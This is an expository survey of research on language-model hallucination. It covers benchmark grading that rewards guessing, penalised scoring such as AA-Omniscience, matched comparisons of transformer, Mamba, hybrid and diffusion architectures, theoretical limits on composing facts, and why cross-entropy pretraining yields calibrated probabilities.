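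"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception was WildBench, where a language model scores replies from 1 to 10, but its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing a hallucination. Benchmarks influence models through developers, who will tend to choose training methods that encourage guessing if they select methods by these scores.

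The remedy they propose is to set a confidence threshold t and write it into each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for four levels of confidence.

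| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

A guess at 60% confidence earns 0.6 points on average under ordinary grading and loses 0.6 at a threshold of 0.75. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but the formula gives 3.)

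India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want two changes to the usual practice. The instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, because how often a model should decline to answer depends on the size of the penalty. They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test has little influence beside hundreds of ordinary benchmarks.

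A stated threshold would also offer a way to test calibration. The best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t and to decline otherwise, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. An examiner can give a model the same questions at several thresholds and check whether it answers fewer of them at 0.9 than at 0.5, and is right more often when it does answer. Because the model doesn't have to state a number, this test avoids the problem of stated confidences that cluster around 95%. But a poor result would be ambiguous, since the model might misjudge its chances or just ignore the instruction.

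### Objections to penalties

Penalties for wrong answers suit some tasks better than others. Kalai and colleagues would add them to SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. But *AA-Omniscience* (2025), in which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis announced its own penalised test, says that a model should never make up facts, while an attempt at new code can be useful even if it might not work. This counts against penalties on SWE-bench, because when a test can easily catch a failure, a high threshold for answering rules out useful attempts.

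High thresholds also make a score sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. At t = 0.9, one error cancels nine right answers. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 0.80 instead of 1, whereas ordinary grading would give it 0.98.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" don't capture doubt that a model expresses by hedging, leaving out a shaky detail or asking what the user meant. They also don't capture how serious an error is. If a single falsehood makes an answer wrong, a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that depends on the user and the task, so any threshold on a general benchmark is somewhat arbitrary.

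Penalties for errors may teach models to decline indiscriminately. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in only 7.3%, but the models that declined most on invented concepts also tended to decline more on real ones. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about entities from a knowledge graph (a database of facts and the links between them), found that GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 49.40%. Under the proposed rule, a model that declines everything scores zero, which is higher than the score of any model that loses more points for errors than it gains for right answers.

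These objections concern how large the penalty should be and where to apply it. They don't justify ordinary grading, which never rewards a model for declining to answer.

### How current models score on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is the clearest current example of a test that penalizes wrong answers. The original set (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept the difficult ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and a grading model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. Models answer without web search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than answering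 incorrectly.

With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the three measures are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, subtracts one point for each error, so it matches a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. But the prompt mentions neither the penalty nor the threshold. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure has followed the instructions, yet it misses points it could have earned by also answering when it was 60% sure. If a model admits that it doesn't know and then offers two possible names, the grader counts the reply as not attempted, so the hedged guess isn't penalized.

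Claude Fable 5.2 leads the December 2026 leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered about 12% of questions wrong and declined or partially answered the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore roughly 12 / 21, or 57%.

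This hallucination rate means that when Fable 5.2 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time. Of the questions it answered either correctly or incorrectly, it got only about 13% wrong. The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 had correctly answered another 30 of the 3,000 questions instead of declining them, it would have made the same number of errors, but its rate would have risen to 12 / 20, or 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and the hallucination rate, subtracted from one, a weight of 5%. With these weights, the 30 extra right answers would slightly lower the model's overall score.

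Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have 4%, and LFM3-1.7B has 8%. The three best net scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different reasoning settings, and the lowest of them is 64, so neither Gemini model can have a net score above 64. At a hallucination rate of 4%, that means an accuracy of at most about 66%. Gemini 4 Carbon must therefore have declined or only partially answered at least about a third of the questions. It may know some of those answers, so its accuracy could understate its knowledge.

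LFM3-1.7B's low rate of 8% doesn't necessarily make it useful. The rate means that it declined or gave a partial answer on 92% of the questions it didn't get right. Its name indicates 1.7 billion weights, and Jackson and colleagues found that smaller open models generally answer fewer questions correctly. If it got only 5% right, for example, it would have declined or given a partial answer on 87% of the whole test, so it would rarely mislead users but would also rarely help them.

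Which model is best depends on how much harm an error does. A hypothetical cautious model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would get 1.6% of the questions wrong. If each error takes off one point, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the cautious model 58, but if each error takes off three points, Fable 5.2 scores 43 and the cautious model 55. A lawyer checking citations might prefer the cautious model, while someone who will look up every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.2.

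These scores are not comparable with those from before October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, took out the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected others, and it now uses a different grading model. Most models score lower on the new set, so Fable 5.2's 67 can't be compared directly with the earlier leaders' scores, although its lead over them is more impressive because the new questions are harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed some graders in August, but found that this moved most models by less than a point on its overall index.

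### What the differences suggest about training

It is better to compare models over time on the original 6,000 questions. The table combines Jackson and colleagues' results from November 2025 with a spring 2026 result from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Some figures are calculated from the published ones with the formulas above and could be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
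|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort (2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude 4.1 Opus got slightly fewer questions right but had the best net score that November because it declined more often. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 18 points and the share of wrong answers fell from 49% to 37%. The hallucination rate still rose, because GPT-5.5 declined a smaller share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

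xAI's models changed in the opposite way. Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the spring 2026 leaderboard, 17% for its newer version and 22% for the older one, compared with 64% for Grok 4. The third-best net score on that leaderboard was 20, and with a rate of 17% Grok 4.20 can't have exceeded it unless its accuracy was above about 32%. So it gave fewer right answers than Grok 4 had, and far fewer wrong ones: between 12% and 17% of all questions, down from 39%. Most of the improvement must have come from declining more.

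Models' guessing rates on the same questions range from 17% to 86%, so the transformer design probably doesn't determine how often a model guesses. Size doesn't explain the range well either. Among open models, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. The amount of reasoning seems to matter little, at least for Fable 5.2, whose rate stays between about 57% and 59% at its three highest reasoning settings. All three settings use the same weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two companies' models would.

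Small open models show the same separation between knowledge and guessing. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the description of the entity in 38.8% of their answers. Llama hallucinated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. *PhantomBench* found that models often fail to use what they know. They hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what an invented concept means, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it exists.

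Post-training is the most likely cause of these differences, because that is where developers can reward a model for declining to answer. The grading argument gives developers a reason not to do this, but it can't explain the differences by itself, since all the companies compete on much the same leaderboards. Some companies may care less about those leaderboards, or may have trained specifically for tests that penalise errors.

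None of this is a controlled comparison. Developers usually don't disclose the size, data or detailed design of their commercial models. Artificial Analysis suggested that size contributed to Grok 4's high accuracy, but it relied on Elon Musk's public statement that the model has 3 trillion weights and on a guess that GPT-5 was smaller. People outside xAI can't tell from the scores whether Grok 4.20 is Grok 4's pretrained network with new post-training or a different network trained on different text. Llama and Gemma have public designs and weights, but their training data and post-training both differ, so comparing their scores can't separate the effects of data and post-training.

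## What changes when only the architecture changes?

Researchers can run a controlled comparison with open models that they can't run with commercial ones. They can train two networks on the same text, with the same tokenizer and objective, and change only the part that moves information between token positions.

In a transformer that part is attention, which keeps a key and a value for every earlier token and can return to any of them. The main alternative is a state-space layer, which reads the text once and keeps a running summary of fixed size. For each new token x it updates the summary h and computes an output y:

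h_t = A·h_(t−1) + B·x_t

y_t = C·h_t + D·x_t

A, B, C and D are matrices. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, some of them depend on the current token, so the layer can retain information about one token and gradually discard information about another. The summary must lose some information when the text is long. Attention avoids this loss, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length.

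### Attention against a running summary

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares five pairs of models with 130 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each pair has a Pythia model, which uses attention, and a Mamba model of about the same size. Both families learned from the same text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer. All are base models, and the program always took the most likely token, so neither post-training nor sampling affects the comparison.

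The largest pair answered 200 SimpleQA questions from memory. Each model got 3 right, and on 182 questions both gave a wrong answer. This is weak evidence that architecture doesn't affect factual recall, because models this small can answer almost none of these questions correctly, so both would score near zero even if architecture did matter.

The same experiment gave a different result on easier questions. Sadi and colleagues also asked for 111 familiar facts, such as national capitals, chemical symbols and the writers of famous books. Mamba answered more of them correctly at every size. The gap was small for the largest pair (103 against 95) and much larger for the pair with about a billion weights (97 against 27). Some training settings also differed within the pairs, so the gap may not come from the layers.

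In the main test, each prompt contained a false version of one fact, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements. The false line came first, in the middle or last in a text of 9 or 31 lines, which makes six prompts per fact and 666 in all. The last column of the table covers only the 31-line texts and only facts that both models had answered correctly without any text.

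| Pythia / Mamba | Facts known, of 111 | Falsehood repeated, of 666 | Repeated although both knew the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 | 92% / 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 | 94% / 51% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 | 97% / 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 | 95% / 75% |

The attention model repeated the falsehood more often in every pair shown, although the smallest pair often couldn't use the text at all, so its results mean little. Four attention models from other families, trained on different data, repeated it in at least 98.8% of the longer texts, so the behavior is not limited to Pythia.

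The gap remains on facts that both models had learned (last column), so it can't be explained by Mamba having learned more facts that contradict the text. To check whether Mamba was failing to read the planted line, Sadi and colleagues planted true statements about facts the model had not learned, so that only the text could supply the right answer. In the longer texts, the 790M Mamba answered 14 of 14 such questions correctly and the 2.8B Mamba 7 of 8. This control is weak for the larger models, because they had already learned nearly all the facts. At 1.4B, where the gap is widest, it covers only six facts, and Mamba got four of them right. The control also can't detect whether a line is harder to use when it competes with a stored answer.

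The effect does not change steadily with size. Mamba's count rises from 427 to 542, falls to 186, then rises to 566, and nothing about state-space layers predicts the drop. There is only one model of each kind at each size, so some of the variation could come from the particular training runs. Text length also matters, since the 2.8B Mamba repeated the falsehood in 94% of the short texts and 76% of the long ones, while Pythia stayed above 95% in both. In an earlier pilot with short texts and easier facts, both 2.8B models repeated every falsehood.

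Mamba's behaviour isn't obviously better. Each prompt began with two worked examples that asked the model to answer only from the text, so a model that answered "Sydney" was following instructions. The experiment measures how far a model defers to its context. A model that defers repeats false statements when the context is wrong, but it also gives true answers when the context corrects something it learned wrongly.

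### Swapping layers inside one model

An earlier comparison, *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite tendency. It tested attention models, recurrent models (which keep a running summary, as Mamba does) and hybrids on 20 tasks. Overall, neither attention nor recurrence led to more hallucination, but there were large differences on single tasks. MemoTrap asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, so a model has to follow the prompt against its memory. FalconMamba, a recurrent model, scored 58.8 on it, while Falcon, an attention model of similar size, scored 38.9. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, FalconMamba scored 0.7 and Falcon 17.5.

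These comparisons hold little fixed except approximate size, since the models learned from different text. FalconMamba averaged higher than Falcon across all the tasks that test recall without a text (39.9 against 33.0), so its near-zero score on PopQA may have more to do with the form of its answers than with a lack of knowledge. The Pythia and Mamba models in this comparison did not show the pattern at all, and Huang and colleagues suggest that they had too little training for it to appear. These results don't directly contradict the planted-falsehood test, but the two differ on whether recurrent models rely more or less on the context, so at most one can reflect a general rule.

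Huang and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment on a single model, LLaMA3-8B. They replaced a quarter or half of its attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers on web text. For comparison, they reset the same share of attention layers to their untrained state and trained those on the same text. They kept the feed-forward parts in every version and gave each version the same instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. In the table, factuality means that answers are true, and faithfulness means that they keep to the given text or instructions. The scores after tuning are the earlier scores plus the published changes.

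| Version of LLaMA3-8B | Factuality before → after tuning | Faithfulness before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of attention layers reset | 43.2 → 44.0 | 31.4 → 35.7 |
| A quarter replaced with Mamba | 42.9 → 42.5 | 35.7 → 35.9 |
| Half of attention layers reset | 39.0 → 40.6 | 30.3 → 34.8 |
| Half replaced with Mamba | 39.1 → 39.6 | 34.3 → 34.5 |

Before tuning, the choice of layer made almost no difference to factuality, while Mamba layers raised faithfulness by about four points. After tuning, the faithfulness gap was 0.3 points or less. Huang and colleagues read this as a sign that recurrent layers are faithful from the start and gain nothing from tuning. Ordinary post-training also removed the one clear advantage of the different architecture. A weakness of the experiment is that all four versions scored well below the original model's 48.1 on factuality, so retraining had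 not repaired the damage from replacing layers. The remaining layers had also learned to work with attention.

### A matched pair trained from scratch

The largest matched pair has about 7 billion weights per model. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took the design of Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, another layer that keeps a running summary. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, with the same objective and nearly the same settings as the transformer. The match is imperfect because the hybrid has 7.0 billion weights to the transformer's 6.8 billion, and it used larger batches and more carefully filtered data in the later stages of pretraining.

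The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens. Its results on open questions were mixed. Right after the main pretraining run, when the comparison is best controlled, it averaged 66.8 on a group of question-answering and text-completion tasks, against the transformer's 68.5. After the later stages, it scored higher on two sets of factual questions, with 64.0 against the transformer's 60.3 on Jeopardy and 34.8 against 32.5 on Natural Questions.

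Merrill and colleagues also put both models through most of the same post-training, and the PopQA scores along the way allow a rough comparison of the effects of architecture and training.

| Stage of post-training | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating long reasoning | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Imitating direct answers | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Preference training | 20.7 | 21.0 |

The two architectures' PopQA scores differ by 4.3 points at the first stage and by 0.3 at the other two. Within the hybrid, moving from one stage to the next changed the score by as much as 8.3 points. Part of that change comes from whether the model reasons before answering, so the stages don't differ in knowledge alone. PopQA counts only right answers, so these scores don't show how often either model stated something false instead of declining.

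Dividing models into those with and without attention is too coarse, because attention-free designs differ among themselves. In smaller runs with identical data and optimizer settings, Merrill and colleagues measured how well different designs predicted the text of benchmark answers, in bits per byte, where lower is better. At about a billion weights, the transformer scored 0.682 and the hybrid 0.669. Of the two attention-free designs, Gated DeltaNet did slightly better than the transformer, at 0.677, and Mamba-2 did worse, at 0.718. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) had reported similarly mixed results at 8 billion weights, where pure Mamba models trained with matched settings equalled a transformer on many tasks but trailed it on MMLU.

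If architecture affects truthfulness through how much a model learns from a given amount of text, we need to explain why some designs learn more than others. Merrill and colleagues propose that language consists of many small tasks, and that a network that can't represent a task exactly has to approximate it with something like a large lookup table, which takes more examples to learn. A more expressive design would then learn more from the same text. But a variant of Gated DeltaNet that they believed to be less expressive learned about as well, which doesn't fit this explanation.

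### Writing in another order

Diffusion language models, such as LLaDA from Nie and colleagues, keep the transformer, although they are often described as a change of architecture. They start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Their training objective and decoding differ from those of an ordinary model, and their attention covers later positions as well as earlier ones.

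*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares two pairs of base models. LLaDA-8B and LLaMA-3-8B have similar layers and a similar size but were trained on different text. Dream-7B started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and was then trained further as a diffusion model, so the two share most of their knowledge. The results on short questions drawn from Wikipedia are below, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other figures.

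| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B (left to right) | 10% | 29% | 61% | 86% |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 4% | 21% | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (left to right) | 9% | 18% | 73% | 89% |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 6% | 27% | 67% | 93% |

Guo and Tan conclude that current diffusion models hallucinate more. This holds for both pairs when counting only the questions each model answered. But in the better-matched pair, Dream declined to answer more often than Qwen and gave fewer wrong answers over the whole test. Both diffusion models did worse on questions about invented things, and Dream treated 98.5% of those things as real, compared with 94.1% for Qwen.

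The differences may partly reflect immature technique. According to Guo and Tan, the diffusion models had to fill blocks of 1,024 tokens without explicit training on blocks that long. Some faulty outputs contained meaningless fragments or switched to coding tutorials, errors that a reader would notice more easily than a wrong date. Guo and Tan also acknowledge that retraining Qwen's weights for diffusion must have changed some of its knowledge.

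Changing the decoding while keeping the weights avoids that problem. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, did this with models that describe pictures. When Dimple wrote captions by diffusion, 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 16.2% when it wrote from left to right. For a model built on LLaDA, the figures were 18.4% and 17.5%. Decoding order therefore has some effect, at least on captions, but most of the false mentions remained with left-to-right decoding.

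### Does an early mistake cause the later ones?

A model that writes from left to right can't take back a token. A popular explanation of long false answers is that the model therefore supports an early mistake with further claims, even though it would have identified the mistake if asked afresh. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found behaviour of this kind on questions whose answers the models had learned.

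Sadi and colleagues tested the explanation on harder questions by asking three instruction-tuned models 200 questions from SimpleQA. They collected 111 replies in which a wrong fact led to at least one further claim. For each reply, they cut the text at the wrong fact, inserted the right one and let the model continue. They repeated this with a different wrong fact, and they also asked each question again without the earlier answer in the context.

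Inserting the right fact reduced the share of replies with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. This drop is weaker support for the popular explanation than it looks, because inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well. After the different wrong fact, 60.8% of continuations were free of errors, compared with 54.6% after the right fact, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the models were asked the 111 questions afresh, they answered only 2 correctly, so they had not been suppressing the right answers but didn't know them.

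So the later errors depend on what the model has already written, but correcting that text has no special effect when the model lacks the surrounding knowledge. The size of this dependence is uncertain because Sadi and colleagues selected replies that contained a chain of claims built on an error, and a fresh continuation of such a reply will tend to contain fewer errors whatever one changes. They did rule out the possibility that the new continuations were just shorter. Most of the replies (72 of 111) came from one small model, ALLaM-2-7B, though the direction was the same for all three models.

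### A proved limit: composing facts

Experiments test particular networks, but a mathematical proof can sometimes show that no network with a given architecture can do a task, whatever its weights. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) contains the result that bears most directly on false answers, which concerns questions that require two facts, one after the other.

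Suppose a prompt lists each employee's supervisor and then each supervisor's office, and the question is where Mira's supervisor works. Answering it requires two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first. Peng and colleagues prove that a single attention layer can't always do this if the lists are long enough.

1. The answer has to appear in the vector at "Mira". Each attention head (one of several copies of the query-key-value computation that run side by side) computes a weighted average over the whole prompt, with weights that depend on Mira's query.
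2. That average is one sum divided by another. The entire list of offices contributes one vector of d numbers to the upper sum and one number to the lower. With H heads and p bits per number, this comes to H(d + 1)p bits.
3. The query contains "Mira" and not yet her supervisor's name. The bits from the office list therefore have to serve for every possible supervisor.
4. Writing down a complete list of n offices takes n·log₂ n bits. If H(d + 1)p is smaller, two different lists must produce the same bits, and the layer will be wrong about at least one of them for some employee.

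If the shortfall is R bits and the offices are assigned at random, the layer is wrong with probability at least R / (3n·log₂ n). An attention layer in Olmo 3 7B has 32 heads with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that gives 32 × 129 × 16, or about 66,000 bits, so the limit begins to apply at roughly 5,300 employees. With 10,000 employees, the list needs about 133,000 bits and the error rate is at least 17%.

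This proof depends on strong assumptions. The model has only one layer, the facts are in the prompt, and the model must answer without writing anything first. A second layer removes the obstacle, because after the first layer the vector at "Mira" can already contain the supervisor's name. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails with a second layer. Their other argument covers any fixed number of layers, but it relies on an unproved conjecture about computer memory and does not establish how large a problem must be before it applies.

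Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the idea to deeper networks without relying on a conjecture. They built a task with a chain of L lookups, each depending on the one before. A transformer with L layers that attends only to earlier tokens needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt's length, while a far smaller network with L + 1 layers can do the task. The theorem shows that, in principle, depth limits how many dependent lookups fit into one pass. It doesn't predict the limits of real models, because it applies only when Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. With the Olmo figures, it would apply to even a single layer only if the prompt's length were a 78-digit number.

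Step-by-step reasoning lets the model do the lookups one at a time. If it writes "Mira's supervisor is Jonas", the name Jonas becomes part of the text, and the next pass through the network needs only one lookup, starting from Jonas. Chen and colleagues prove that a small one-layer transformer can complete the chain this way, although a network with L layers would have to be very wide to do it in one pass. The number of written steps grows with the length of the chain, and a wrong step will usually make the later ones wrong too.

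Replacing attention with a running summary doesn't remove the limit. *Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) proves nearly the same theorem for one state-space layer, with (d² + d)p bits in place of H(d + 1)p.

Most questions concern facts stored in the weights, which the proofs do not cover, so how much this affects real models is a separate question. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* taught models invented facts through fine-tuning.

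In the 2024 experiments, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts without written steps, though they could combine an invented fact with a familiar one. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to chain facts this way, but need a great deal of training data and more layers as the chains grow. Commercial models vary widely in this ability. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without written steps, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, which was still better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

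*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) uses the Olmo pair to compare the effect of written reasoning with the effect of architecture. It tests versions of both models with and without training in long reasoning on five kinds of artificial puzzle that require looking things up and keeping track of changes. Reasoning made the largest difference. On a puzzle about chains of collisions, both models stayed near chance without reasoning and, when the chains were short, came close to a perfect score with it. On longer chains, the hybrid got 94% right and the transformer 49%. The transformer did better on layered arithmetic, which needs many separate lookups, scoring 56% to the hybrid's 30%. Some failures occurred because the model ran out of space before giving an answer.

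Where it applies, the composition limit restricts how often a network can be right, but it doesn't force the network to say anything false. A network that can't work out Mira's supervisor's office could still spread its probability over many offices or decline to answer, depending on its training. The limit also can't explain most errors on SimpleQA, where the model is missing one fact rather than failing to combine several.

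### The missing calibration test

None of the matched comparisons described here reports a calibration measure among its main results. They count right answers, false answers or repeated falsehoods.

A few findings come close to isolating the effect of architecture. Sadi and colleagues cite their own separate evaluation of five open models, in which 77.4% of wrong answers contained no hedge, but it did not compare matched architectures. Atabuzzaman and Thomas found that diffusion models often settled on falsely mentioned objects late and with low confidence. That finding concerns discrimination, or how well such signals separate true mentions from false ones, and ordinary models may have signals of their own that do this.

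The hybrid Olmo reached the transformer's pretraining loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. Pretraining loss is a proper score, but as with the Brier score, the total doesn't show whether an improvement comes from better calibration. It also covers every token on a page, most of which have nothing to do with facts.

The experiment would need few resources. The Pythia and Mamba weights are public, and a researcher could turn the 111 familiar facts into multiple-choice questions, record the probability of each option, and compute ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for both models in a pair. Since Mamba was correct on more of the facts, the researcher would first have to match the models on accuracy, as Yang and colleagues did.

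## Why does pretraining give sound probabilities and false statements at once?

The Pythia, Mamba and Olmo models differ in their layers, but they all learned by minimizing cross-entropy, the average logarithmic penalty on the next token over the text. This objective pushes a base model towards sound probabilities, but it also leads the model to produce false statements, even if every page it learned from is true.

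### What the penalty rewards

Suppose that 70% of the pages containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". If a model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the rest, its average penalty on these pages is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of Canberra | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | 0.693 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 1.389 |

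The slope of the average loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7. Compared with a model that gives Canberra 70%, one that gives it 99% has a slightly lower loss on most pages but a much higher loss on the others, so its average loss is higher.

If 70% of the training pages named Sydney as Australia's capital and 30% named Canberra, a model would get the lowest cross-entropy loss by giving Canberra a probability of 0.3. Cross-entropy therefore rewards calibration to the text, whether or not the text is true.

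Where the training text is correct, a model that is calibrated to the text is also calibrated about the facts. Suppose the text correctly answers 1,000 questions about whether some minor river flows north or south. The answer is "south" for 700 of them, and the network learns nothing that separates those rivers from the other 300. The best probability for "south" is then 0.7 for every river. When the model gives "south" 70% confidence for other rivers like these, it will be right about 70% of the time, although it has no information about any particular one. On TruthfulQA's questions, much of the text is wrong, so a model can match the text closely and still be badly miscalibrated about the facts.

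Calibration alone doesn't require much knowledge. Even a trigram model can have calibrated next-word probabilities on its training text, although it often writes ungrammatical sentences. It is less obvious why a model should be calibrated about whole answers, which it never had to predict as units.

### Adding up answers by meaning

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, but the training objective doesn't group them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether a base model's probabilities are still calibrated when added up by meaning. They use a collapsing function to assign every possible reply to a group. The model's confidence is the total probability of its most probable group, and its answer counts as right if that group is the correct one. They estimate these probabilities by drawing 50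 replies and counting how many fall in each group, so the confidence is the agreement measure from earlier, applied to the most common answer.

Their explanation starts from what a miscalibrated model could gain. Take the questions on which a model puts 70% of its probability on the largest group, and suppose that this group is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss with a simple rule, which is to scale down every reply in the largest group on such questions and scale up the rest. Let c be the confidence and a the share of right answers. Multiply the probability of each reply in the largest group by e^τ, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to one. The average penalty changes by

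−aτ + ln(1 − c + c·e^τ)

At τ = 0, this expression has a slope of c − a. A small negative τ lowers the penalty if the model is overconfident, and a small positive τ lowers it if the model is underconfident. If c equals a, changing τ cannot lower the penalty. In the example, the best multiplier is 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 60% and the penalty by 0.023 per question.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version. A model is perfectly calibrated by their measure on a set of questions exactly when no rule of this form would lower its loss on them. The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping replies, and they also prove a version for nearly calibrated models. This condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, and a model that can answer few of the questions can meet it.

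Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining removes such improvements if they are easy for the network to learn. An earlier theorem they cite partly supports this. Roughly, if a small network can represent the corrections, then the best network of a slightly larger size has none left to make. Real training might not find the best network, though. The incentive to make corrections also fades quickly as confidence approaches accuracy, because the gain shrinks with the square of the gap between them. A model with 70% confidence that is right 69% of the time would reduce its loss by only about 0.0002 per question by closing the gap.

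The remaining step concerns when the correction is easy. The model writes one token at a time, so to make "a reply that means Paris" less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, before the reply exists. For this it needs g, the probability that the reply will end up in the largest group once a given token has been added. The corrected probabilities are

new probability = old probability × (1 + (e^τ − 1)·g) / constant

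Suppose the largest group is Paris, with the figures from the example. "Paris" as a first token determines the answer, so g is 1 and the token's probability falls by 14%. For "Rome", g is 0 and the probability rises by a third. "The" doesn't determine the answer, so g stays at 0.7 and the token's probability doesn't change.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this correction if it receives these values of g as inputs, but they don't prove that training would produce such a circuit. The value of g depends only on the answer the model is about to give, so the model has to predict its own answer but not whether that answer is true.

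| Step in the explanation | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration is the same as having no gain left from rescaling the largest group | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easy gains | Assumed, with a partial theorem behind it |
| The rescaling is easy for a model that can foresee its answer | Proved that a small circuit can do it, not that training finds one |
| Foreseeing the answer from the question alone is enough | Heuristic, tested by experiment |

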